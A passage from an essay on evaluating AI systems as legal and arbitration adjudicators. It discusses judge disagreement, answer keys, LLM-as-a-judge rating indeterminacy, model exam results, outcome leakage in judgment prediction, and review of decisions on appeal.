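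In one exercise of this kind, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges in and around New York to sentence offenders using the same 20 files. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges were not unanimous about whether the offender should go to prison. But unanimity is hard to reach among 50 people. If 95% of judges favoured prison in some case, a group of 50 would be unanimous only about 8% of the time. The result shows that disagreement on identical files was common, but not that most of the cases split the judges evenly. Federal judges also had unusually wide discretion over sentences then, so the figure is a poor guide to how often arbitrators would disagree about a change order.

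Past decisions can give a lower limit on how often judges disagree when cases are assigned at random, as they more or less were in the New York bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 60% of a similar group. Given the same 100 defendants, they would disagree about at least 20. They could disagree about as many as 60, since the stricter judge might also release people whom the lenient one would jail. Two judges with the same release rate might disagree often or never, and we couldn't tell which from their rates alone.

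### Using split decisions

A cheaper method uses disagreements that courts have already published. Appeal courts usually hear cases in panels, and a judge who disagrees with the majority can write a dissent. In a split decision, therefore, experts considered the same materials and reached different conclusions.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used hard cases to test how far advocates can sway a language model. Following earlier work by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, they treated any appellate decision with at least one dissent as hard, so their "hard" questions are in effect contested cases. The method assumes that appellate judges are competent and are trying to give the best answer.

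Suttle and Lillis's set contains 15 cases, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They drew the US cases at random from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection, and for the English and Irish cases they took each court's five most recent split decisions at the time. For the English and Irish cases, they gave a language model all the opinions, majority and dissenting, and had it write three paragraphs on the facts and two on the arguments. The US summaries came from the same procedure.

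A dissent is good evidence that a case is contested, though not conclusive. If 95% of judges would decide a case the same way, a random panel of three would still split 14% of the time. The absence of a dissent is much weaker evidence that a case is settled. If judges divide 60 to 40 on a case, a panel of three would be unanimous 28% of the time even if its members never spoke to each other. The real rate is probably higher, because panel members discuss cases and writing a dissent takes work. An institution can use split decisions to find contested cases, but it should not assume that unanimous ones are settled.

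Split decisions also leave out disagreements about facts, which matter in arbitration. Appeal judges mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact and argue about the law, whereas the dispute over the oral approval may depend on whether the manager said "go ahead". A summary based on the judges' opinions has the same limitation, because it presents the facts after a court has settled them. Arbitration institutions will also find few split decisions in their own records, because a single arbitrator hearing a small construction claim has no colleague to dissent.

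### Asking for every defensible answer

An arbitrator's vote on the outcome does not show how strong she thinks the case for that outcome is. If she votes for the owner, she may think that the contractor has no case, or she may think that either result is defensible and slightly prefer one.

AI developers also face this problem when they use one large language model (LLM) to rate another's outputs, for example as toxic or helpful, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*. To check the rating model, they usually collect ratings from several people, reduce them to a single "gold label" for each item, and count how often the model matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong when more than one rating is reasonable but raters are told to choose only one, an instruction called *forced choice*. The paper proposes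 instead asking each rater for a *response set*, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable.

Two hypothetical change-order files each go to ten arbitrators, who must each pick a winner. In file A, all ten think that either party could properly win, but eight choose the owner because they favour the written term when in doubt. In file B, eight think that only the owner can properly win, and two think that only the contractor can. Both votes are 8 to 2 for the owner, so a system that finds for the contractor would be marked wrong in both files, even though all ten arbitrators accept that answer in file A and eight reject it in file B.

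An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the theory behind this example. It models a rating in stages. A careful rater would accept some set of answers. Inattention may change the set she reports, and if she has to give one answer, she picks from that set according to some habit, such as favouring the written term. The paper includes a proof that, even if raters never make mistakes, their single answers reveal which sets of answers they accept only when the available options cover every possible set. A yes-or-no question has no option for a rater who accepts both answers. Adding "maybe", and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, fixes the problem. For the contractor's claim, the options would be "owner", "contractor" and "either".

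Forced choice is most misleading when people and models break ties in opposite directions. Suppose one AI system correctly judges that both results are defensible in every file like A, and then favours the contractor. Another system overlooks the contractor's argument and finds for the owner. The second system will match the majority vote more often, although its analysis is worse. Guerdan and colleagues simulated many such combinations and found that agreement with a single majority label was an unreliable way to choose between systems when raters had too few options and broke ties in the opposite direction from the systems.

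Careless mistakes by the human raters mattered less in these simulations. They tend to lower every candidate's score, so the ranking often stays the same, whereas tie-breaking habits affect both the humans and the systems and can differ between them. The number of ratings mattered more. With one rating per item, 30% of the decisions to allow or block an item differed from what the whole population of raters would have decided. With the missing option added, one rating per item was enough to select systems as good as those selected using three ratings without it.

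The researchers also tested the idea on a real dataset of online comments. Its raters had chosen among options that included "not toxic or hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who picked this option would also have accepted "toxic". Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made decisions closest to the human raters' when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or 40%. Ranking the models by agreement with the majority label put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first every time, because forced-choice labels do not change with the assumption.

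The final paper by Guerdan and colleagues covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. In the worst case they report, the standard method selected a judge system that performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. These were rating tasks rather than lawsuits, but the cause is likely to be present in arbitration too, because an award has to name a winner even when the arbitrator thinks either side could properly win.

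An institution can collect both kinds of answer by asking each arbitrator which outcomes a competent colleague could defend, and then which one she would choose. Answers to the first question can be unreliable, because a lazy arbitrator can accept every outcome and a proud one may accept only her own. Requiring a short written reason for each accepted outcome would discourage arbitrators from accepting everything. Comparing the two answers may also reveal cases in which all ten arbitrators choose the owner but most of them think the contractor could properly have won. A tester should not count a decision for the contractor in such a case as a clear error, even though the vote was unanimous.

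### Scoring the two groups separately

Suppose an institution has sorted 100 test cases into two groups. Seventy are settled cases, which human judges all decide the same way. The other 30 are contested cases, which split human judges 60 to 40 and have two defensible outcomes. The institution scores each system by its expected *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which the system reaches the same outcome as a randomly chosen human judge.

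A system that always takes the majority view agrees with that judge in all 70 settled cases and, on average, in 60% of the 30 contested ones, for a score of 70 + 18 = 88. No system can do better on average. A second human judge, chosen at random, agrees with the first in a contested case if both take the majority view or both take the minority view. The chance of that is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so the second judge scores 70 + 15.6 = 85.6 on average.

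| Decision-maker | Agreement in 70 settled cases | Agreement in 30 contested cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the majority view | 70 | 18 | 88% |
| Second human judge | 70 | 15.6 | 85.6% |
| Wrong in 5% of settled cases, otherwise takes the majority view | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5% |
| Right in every settled case, takes the minority view in every contested one | 70 | 12 | 82% |

The system in the third row makes 3.5 clear mistakes per 100 cases and the one in the last row makes none, but the third-row system has the higher overall score. A system that takes the majority view in contested cases could get six settled cases wrong and still tie with the one that never makes a clear mistake. An institution that chose by overall score would accept plainly wrong awards in exchange for more popular answers to questions on which the experts disagree.

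The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. If 90 of the 100 cases were settled, the system that errs in 5% of settled cases would score 91.5%, which is higher than the best possible score on the original test. A vendor could make a worse system look better by choosing easier cases.

Separate scores avoid both problems. On the settled cases, the system in the third row scores 95% and all the others score 100%. The institution can then read the mistakes one by one, and should do so even when there are only one or two, because an apparent error might be a defensible decision in a contested case that was wrongly sorted as settled. Under the rule that calls a case settled when nine out of ten adjudicators agree, one or two of the 30 contested cases would probably be sorted this way.

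Agreement on the contested cases should be recorded but shouldn't count as a grade, since the second human judge scores only 52% and the system that always takes the majority view scores only 60%. A system that takes the minority view every time is odd enough to investigate, since it might always favour owners, for example, or give too much weight to written terms. The institution would have to look at how the system reaches its decisions, because a bias and a reasonable minority view could produce the same agreement rate.

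## Testing settled questions against an answer key

Once an institution has separated its settled cases from its contested ones, it can test a system on the settled cases much as a law school examines its students. This requires an *answer key*, a set of expert-written answers that testers use in place of ground truth.

### Writing the key

The easiest questions to mark combine a clear rule with undisputed facts. Suppose a contract gives the contractor 14 days to notify the owner of a claim, and the file shows when the period began and when the contractor gave notice. Nearly every arbitrator will agree on whether the notice was late. If the contract says "within a reasonable time" instead, the question belongs in the key only when the delay was so short or so long that they would still agree. The key should also include cases where a clear rule has a clear exception, such as a statute that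 overrides the clause. Otherwise a system could get full marks by matching the wording of the contract to the file.

Experts should write their answers separately before comparing them, and should record acceptable reasons as well as the result. A system that guesses will name the right winner in about half of two-party claims, but it will rarely guess the right clause and calculation too. Since competent arbitrators sometimes reach the same result by different reasoning, the key should list each line of reasoning that the experts accept. It should also list errors that make an answer unacceptable even when the result is correct, such as relying on a clause that isn't in the contract.

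*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reproduces official answers for the written case in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The ten-day limit for the appeal ended on Saturday 3 May, but the law extends a deadline that falls on a non-working day, so the appellant had until Monday 5 May. He paid a fee of 20,000 złoty when the correct fee was 15,000. The losing side owes 18,760 złoty in costs, made up of the correct fee, 3,600 for a lawyer and 160 for travel. Most of the answers cite the legal provision behind them, and a marker can check each answer without deciding whether the judgment is good overall.

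Test questions lose much of their value once they are public, because language models are trained on online text that may include the questions and their answers. An institution can reduce this risk by writing new questions and keeping them off the internet until the test is over.

Developers can also fit a system too closely to old questions without the model having memorised anything. Karp and colleagues prepared for the exam with 249 questions from previous years and chose the most elaborate of several search systems for supplying models with legal texts, because it had done best on those questions. With it, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 88.4% of the old questions correctly but only 74% of the 50 new ones. Without any search system, its score fell much less, from 77.9% to 72%. The examiners said the questions differed in difficulty, which may explain part of both falls. But a simpler search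 system, tried after the exam, scored 84% on the new questions, so the team's favourite had probably owed some of its lead to the old ones. (A gap of ten points is only five questions here, so chance may have played a part too.)

### A war crimes appeal

Legal scholars ran experiments on human judges before anyone gave the same cases to a language model. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers used a 2 × 2 design, creating four versions of the case by independently varying how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal issue). Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more.

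In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges from the original experiment. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had decided the same case resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried and failed to make the model decide more like the judges by varying its instructions.

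This experiment has no complete answer key. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, so a competent judge might properly decline to follow it. The sympathy test is easier to interpret, because the defendant's likeability was legally irrelevant and should not have changed the outcome, whichever outcome was right. But with 31 judges split across four versions, each version had only about eight, so a couple of judges deciding differently could noticeably change the comparison.

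### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The researchers' next experiment is closer to a test with an answer key. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to make a *choice of law*, which means deciding which state's law governs a dispute connected to more than one state. The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.

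Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. That gives the following key:

| Court sits in | Accident happened in | Both parties live in | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law |
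| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, which made eight versions in all.

Posner and Saran gave this problem to GPT-5 in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 made the expected choice every time and the judges 52% of the time, according to *AI jako soudce*, a report in the Czech trade publication Computertrends. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

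That comparison is arithmetically correct, but judges who weren't guessing could also score 50%. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A judge who applied the law of the accident state in every court would get the same score, because that law is the right choice in both Wyoming rows and the wrong one in both South Dakota rows. A judge who always chose Kansas law, perhaps because she preferred its result, would also score 50%. These three judges can be distinguished by their scores in the separate rows, but not by their overall scores.

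The same caution applies to the other models in the study. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%. GPT-4.1 may have been inconsistent, or it may have consistently followed one wrong principle.

Klerman and Spamann's experiment had been in print for years when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the model may have learned about it in training. GPT-4.1 came out only months earlier and probably had a similar chance to, which suggests that exposure alone was not enough for a perfect score. Changing the states, facts and wording would be an easy way to check whether GPT-5 relied on that exposure. It would also broaden the test, because all eight versions ask essentially the same legal question. A perfect score is good evidence that GPT-5 can answer that question, but a construction arbitrator needs to answer hundreds of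 others.

### When a judge departs from the expected answer

Wyoming's approach is a *rule* because it ties the result to a particular fact, the place of the accident. South Dakota's is a *standard*, which names a general consideration and leaves the judge to work out what it requires in each case. Rules make results easier to predict than standards do, but they can produce bad results in unusual cases that their drafters did not foresee, which standards handle better.

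Posner and Saran counted every departure from the expected choice as an error. According to Computertrends, they also acknowledged that a judge applying a standard has some discretion, and that apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a bad result. This is a reasonable defence of the judges in the South Dakota versions, where the answer key depends on how Klerman and Spamann read the standard, but a much weaker one in the Wyoming versions, where the judge only has to look up where the cars collided.

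In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran had defended the human judges more strongly. The US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes their view that the judges' "apparent weakness" is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome. Posner and Saran added that GPT-4o had decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must conclude that GPT-4o is worse than the professionals.

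This last step doesn't follow. Experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring how likeable a defendant is. A defendant's likeability is also a poor sign that a rule is about to produce an injustice, so the war crimes appeal offers little evidence that the judges were using their freedom well.

The car accident gives somewhat better evidence for deliberate judgment. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Some may have found the cap unjust. But Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising the experiment, also noted that judges who should have applied the "most significant relationship" standard tended to follow the older accident-state rule. That looks more like habit than a considered objection to the law.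 Posner himself said in an April 2026 lecture that some of the judges had made factual or legal mistakes, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The researchers could have separated mistakes from judgment by showing the argument for the expected answer to the judges who departed from it and letting them vote again, as an institution would when sorting its own cases. Until someone does this, the car accident doesn't count as settled under the nine-in-ten test, even though half of its versions depend on a very clear rule. An institution that writes its answer key from legal texts alone will include some cases like this, so it should also have practising arbitrators answer the questions before it scores a machine on them.

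An arbitration institution's own objective partly settles the dispute about good judging. If the system's job is to reach the result the contract and governing law require, a draft that ignores a valid damages cap because the cap seems harsh is wrong. The same draft could be right if the parties had authorised the arbitrator to decide by what seems fair.

### Three AI candidates for a Polish tribunal

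Choosing between two states' laws is a small part of deciding a case. The Polish exam that Karp and colleagues used asks candidates to write a judgment, which a human committee marks. The researchers took the exam using GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. They worked under the same time limits as the human candidates, after those candidates had finished and without seeing the questions in advance. They submitted their software's output uncorrected.

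On the multiple-choice paper, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, with 20 correct answers out of 50, but it had time for only 30 questions because of limits on how fast the team could send it requests. The written paper was worth 100 points, and passing required at least 50 points and no fundamental errors. All three models scored below 50 and made fundamental errors.

The committee gave every model zero for its use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue and, in the committee's view, invented a problem that was not in the case. Bielik gave its judgment a date before the appeal. GPT-4.1's draft looked enough like a real judgment to impress the committee at first, and the committee noticed its faults only on closer reading.

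Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the three drafts. They gave it a *rubric*, a list of scoring criteria, based on the committee's own, along with the official answers. Its marks were very different:

| Draft by | Committee's total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total, out of 100 | Committee on legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o on legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
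| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three. Its best and worst marks were only 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee's. The two sets of marks were similar for language and style, so GPT-4o was lenient mostly on the law.

The committee knew it was marking AI work, which may have made it harsher. The researchers had wanted a blind test, but they could not legally disclose the exam questions before the recruitment results came out. The committee said the drafts were so much worse than human ones that knowing the source made no difference. People are not very good at judging their own bias, but bias does not explain mistakes such as citing an article that does not exist.

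The paper's title claims more than this comparison can support, since it involved only one AI marker and three drafts. But the comparison shows that a marker given the right answers won't necessarily use them. For instance, the official answers stated that a one-person panel was correct, and GPT-4.1's draft named a larger one. It would probably work better to ask an AI marker whether the draft names a one-person panel, and then separately whether it gets the deadline right, than to ask for a mark out of 30. An institution could also plant errors in good drafts and see whether the marker finds them. It should do this before anyone uses the marks as rewards in training, because a lenient marker would teach a system to write more drafts like these.

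### Why GPT-5 did well and the Polish candidates failed

The choice of model probably explains part of the difference. GPT-4.1 did badly on both tests, scoring 50% on the car accident and 37 points in Poland. GPT-5 scored 100% on the car accident but was not tested on the Polish questions.

The tasks also differed. GPT-5 had to identify the right legal test and apply it to a few stated facts, while the Polish candidates had to find the relevant provisions, resolve about a dozen issues and combine the answers in a formal judgment. GPT-4.1 did much better on Polish law when Karp and colleagues divided the work into narrow questions. On 101 past cases, it extracted or worked out details such as the filing date and the required fee with about 98% accuracy. So its failure on the written paper doesn't mean it was unable to apply Polish rules at all.

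Differences in scoring also mattered. The 100% and 52% figures count how often a decision-maker chose the expected law, whereas the Polish exam gave far less weight to the outcome than to the legal reasoning. The committee considered Claude's decision largely correct but gave it only 30 points. It might have passed a test scored only on which party won. GPT-5's reasoning may also have been good, since Posner and Saran reported that it made no logical errors and invented nothing, but the percentages do not measure reasoning.

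An institution that wants software to draft full awards should give more weight to the exam, but one that only wants it to check deadlines can learn more from the narrow tests.

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either study on a model released in 2026. The nearest substitutes are general legal benchmarks. The Australian law firm Allens found that the average mark for legal substance among the models it tested each year rose from 1.92 out of 5 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025. But Vals AI's *CaseLaw leaderboard*, now archived, puts GPT-4.1 at 70%, slightly ahead of both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5 at 66%. Newer models may well do better on the Polish exam, but these results give an institution little reason to assume so without rerunning its own test each time the model changes.

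### Whether a plausible answer is a reliable one

Some judges and scholars already use language models to interpret legal texts. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), argue that advocates of this practice have shown that models can write convincing interpretations, but not that anyone should rely on them.

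They identify two gaps in the evidence. The *reliability gap* is that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of a question can reverse the answer. They compare a single exchange with a chatbot to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who improvises the questions. The *epistemic gap* is that even a perfectly repeatable method may measure the wrong thing. A large, careful survey of breakfast-cereal buyers would not tell anyone the temperature of the sun. Similarly, a model could interpret "landscaping" the same way a thousand times and still not match what the parties to the policy would have understood.

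The Polish exam supports Grimmelmann and colleagues' warning about fluent text, since GPT-4.1's draft briefly misled even experienced adjudicators. Their criticism applies most directly to demonstrations in which someone asks a chatbot a question and finds the answer persuasive. The best reply to it is that an answer key lets testers measure accuracy instead of relying on that impression. If experts have fixed the answers in advance, testers can vary the wording, run each question many times and count the mistakes. They don't need a theory of how the model understands language, just as examiners can mark a student's paper without a theory of how the student thinks. Grimmelmann and colleagues allow that the gaps might be bridged, and they discuss trademark surveys and the statistical study of large collections of text as other empirical methods that have had to gain acceptance in court.

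But this reply works only for the kinds of question the answer key covers. Reliably applying notice periods doesn't show that a system can decide whether a contractor reasonably relied on a manager's word.

It also leaves part of the objection unanswered. Grimmelman and colleagues hold that a legal decision gets its authority from the work of reasoning from the legal materials to a conclusion, which a model can imitate without doing. Posner made the related point in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. An answer key can establish that the written reasons are correct and support the result. That may be enough for an arbitrator who will check the reasons herself before signing. If nobody will check them, the institution has to decide whether it owes the losing party a correct explanation or the reasons that actually led to the decision.

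## Using human decisions as the standard

An answer key takes a lot of expert time to write, and it covers only settled questions. An arbitration institution already has a much larger set of answers in its archive, because every decided case ends in an award. The institution could give an AI adjudicator the files from 2,000 old cases, without the awards, and count how often the system names the party that won.

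This agreement rate is useful for detecting problems. Past arbitrators presumably got most settled cases right, so if a system disagrees with them 40% of the time, it is either making many mistakes or applying a different view of the law, and someone should find out which. A high rate mainly shows that the system would decide cases as the arbitrators have. Disagreement among the arbitrators limits how high the rate can go, and several features of the archive can change the rate even when the quality of the system's decisions stays the same.

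### Scoring well without reading the file

If arbitrators upheld 70% of past claims, a program that always answers "claim upheld" will agree with them on 70% of those claims. A system that read every page and scored 75% would be only five percentage points better. Reporting agreement separately for upheld and rejected claims reveals the program's weakness, because it would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

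Another version of this fault arises when a test includes claims nobody made. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024) note in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that researchers often give a model the facts of a case and ask which of a long list of laws someone violated. "Not violated" then counts as correct both when the court rejected an allegation and when no one made one. If a test based on a construction dispute listed 20 possible breaches and the contractor had alleged only one, a program that answered "no" to everything would get at least 19 right. The test should include only the claims the parties made.

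Counting winners also ignores how much each side won. If an arbitrator awarded the contractor $20,000 of the $60,000 he claimed, the archive might record a win for him, and a system that awarded the full amount would appear to agree with the arbitrator. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) had language models assess insurance and domain-name disputes in more detail. The models named the stronger party, accepted or rejected each side's individual demands, and rated each argument as strong or weak.

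### Facts written after the decision

Researchers have long tried to predict court decisions with software, a task known as *legal judgment prediction*. Among the older studies, Pawar and colleagues cite one by Medvedeva and others that predicted violations found by the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 75%. Valvoda and colleagues cite a 2017 model that reached 70% on US Supreme Court cases using details such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's decision, instead of the legal text.

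Most studies that did use text took the facts from the published judgment. Valvoda and colleagues point out that judges write those facts after deciding the case, as part of their argument for the result. This makes the outcome artificially easy to predict. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) adds that judges usually settle the facts only when they reach judgment, so a forecaster could not have them beforehand. When Medvedeva and others later used documents from before the judgment, their models did worse.

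In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest had other outcomes, such as an order for more evidence. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words or word fragments long. A language model had written the summaries under instructions meant to exclude outcomes, but human experts still found language that revealed the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

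The best system looked only at which three-word phrases appeared in the text. To find out what it relied on, the researchers had a language model pick out which of the system's 5,000 phrases might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and it picked 200. The researchers then tested the system with and without those phrases, and compared it with two legal experts who had the same short texts.

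They scored everyone by *macro-F1*. For each outcome, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct and the share of cases with that outcome that the predictor correctly identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. On the overall mix of claims, always answering "loss" would agree with the tribunal 49% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 22 out of 100.

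| Predictor | Macro-F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based system, full text | 62.27 |
| Same system, 200 phrases removed from the test | 60.85 |
| System retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| System trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.07 |
| DeepSeek language model, shown five examples | 54 |
| Human experts | about 51 |
| DeepSeek language model, shown no examples | 47 |

A system given only the 200 phrases beat the human experts, so beating experts on this test is not evidence of legal skill. The experts probably scored low partly because a short summary contains little information about a case.

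Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when they can but still find useful information without them. The second claim is less well supported. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor about which were giveaways only 53% of the time, so it probably missed some. Its list also included "unauthorised deduction from", which looks like part of the name of a common wage claim, and a lawyer would know the type of claim before the hearing. The true effect of the giveaways could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

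An arbitration institution can largely avoid the problem because it holds the parties' original submissions. In a case decided on documents alone, the system can read exactly what the arbitrator read. New cases are better still, because if the system answers before the human does, nothing in the file can reflect the human's decision, and the decision cannot have been in the model's training data. Hasday describes a proposal by David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho that government agencies adopting AI tools send a random sample of their cases through ordinary human review and compare the results.

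Kapoor and colleagues would still not use such systems to make decisions, or even to give a judge final recommendations. But they think a well-tested predictor could help people study which features of legal briefs are associated with poor outcomes.

### What the archive leaves out and what it preserves

Lawyers usually exchange arguments before anyone goes to court, and Valvoda and colleagues note that this most often ends in a settlement. Settled disputes leave no human decision to compare with an AI's. A cheap AI arbitrator may attract claims that people used to negotiate or drop, and its agreement with human decisions on the claims people once thought worth arbitrating is weak evidence that it would decide these well.

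When past decisions are the standard, any bias in them also counts as correct. Suppose an institution's arbitrators have tended to doubt oral evidence from contractors who had no lawyer. A system that learned to do the same would score higher than one that treated all contractors alike. The agreement rate cannot reveal this bias because it is part of the standard. Old awards may also apply law that has since changed, so the institution should remove those awards before testing and have people review a sample of the rest.

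A standard based on human decisions also has to specify which decision to match when several people have ruled on the same dispute. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) asks whether "outcome" means the first ruling or the final one after all appeals. Pawar and colleagues give an example from India. A truck owner and his insurer disagreed about whether thieves took the truck before or after the policy began. A district commission told the owner to go to a civil court. A state commission ordered the insurer to pay, and the national commission upheld that order. A system that ruled for the owner would match the state and national decisions but not the district one.

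### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is an online market where people bet on questions about politics, sport and other events. To settle each question before paying the winners, it uses a system run by UMA, a blockchain protocol. A person proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer becomes final unless someone challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on it, and larger stakes carry more weight.

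In one market, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some bettors called this a suit, while others said it wasn't one because the pieces did not match or he had no tie. Trading on the market exceeded $200 million. The final answer was "no", and many bettors were angry.

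In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether five language models would match the final answers to 259 disputed questions. Each model could search the web and answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final answer in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of it built for web search in 71.4%.

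Wen and colleagues say that even the lowest of these scores is far above chance, but they don't report what share of the questions ended in "no". If 80% had, a program that always answered "no" would have beaten both versions of GPT-4o. The models may also have seen the answers. The researchers told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but this was just an instruction in the prompt, and a search could have returned later news of the result.

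Some of the questions may also have been easy. The typical history in the paper is "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved", which suggests that in some cases nobody challenged the second proposal and the question never reached a vote.

Even without these problems, the meaning of 90% agreement would depend on whether a vote can be wrong. If it can, like a ruling by Hart's official scorer, a model that copied a mistaken vote about Zelenskyy's outfit would get credit for a mistake. If "suit" means whatever the token holders decide, as in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, agreement measures only how well the model predicts their votes.

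The answer probably differs between questions. Sports made up nearly a third of the disputed events, and anyone can look up who won a match. If people with no money at stake had first separated the clear questions from the unclear ones, agreement on the clear ones could have counted as accuracy. On questions like the suit, agreement would show only how closely a model resembled the voters.

### Matching decisions on appeal

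If an AI judge is scored on how closely it matches the human judge it might replace, it can equal that judge but never do better, because any difference counts against it even when the human was wrong. Hasday proposes scoring both against judges one level higher. A court would assign cases at random to human and AI judges and record how often the court above agreed with each. He would also compare how often losing parties appealed, since a bad decision gives them more reason to.

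He limits the idea to decisions based on a written record, because an appeal judge who never saw a witness cannot check whether the trial judge was right to believe the witness. He would also exclude cases in which the higher court overrules its own precedent, since the lower judge had a duty to follow that precedent at the time.

Court hierarchies are based on the assumption that higher judges are more accurate. Hasday relies on this assumption and cites Justice Robert Jackson's remark that the US Supreme Court's members are "infallible only because we are final", though the remark is at least as good a warning against the assumption. Still, appeal judges usually have more time and often work in panels, so their decisions are probably a better standard than those of the judges they review.

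A bigger difficulty is that the parties choose which cases to appeal, so a judge who makes fewer mistakes can have a higher reversal rate. Suppose a human judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the losing parties appeal half of the mistakes and 10% of the 900 correct decisions. If the appeal court is always right, it reverses 50 of the 140 appealed decisions, or 36%. Suppose an AI judge makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 similar cases. The losing parties again appeal half of the mistakes, but they appeal only 2% of the correct decisions because the AI judge's reasons are so clear. The court then reverses 25 of the 44 appealed decisions, or 57%.

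This problem is worse when higher courts pick their own cases. The US Supreme Court reviews about 0.1% of the decisions of the federal appeals courts, and it doesn't pick them to be typical. Hasday therefore proposes that higher courts review a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appeals.

His main example is the US immigration system, where 23 judges on the Board of Immigration Appeals review the decisions of about 650 immigration judges. Parties take about one in four of the board's decisions to a federal appeal court, which has to hear nearly all of them. He would promote some board members to a new court that reviews random cases, and give their old seats to AI judges. The human standard may be low here, since a federal appeal court reported in 2005 that it had reversed the board, in whole or in part, in 40% of the previous year's cases.

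Random review removes the selection problem, but agreement on appeal can still be weak evidence that a decision was right. Appeal judges often defer to the judge below, so they may uphold a decision they would not have made. In a contested case, they might uphold either result. Reviewers in such a test should decide the case independently before they see the lower decision.

An arbitration institution would have to set up its own process for reviewing awards, because courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes about a contract. It could send a random sample of awards, some by human arbitrators and some by the AI system, to a panel of three senior arbitrators. This would be expensive, but the institution could reuse the panel's decisions to test later versions of the system.

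### Copying the majority of judges

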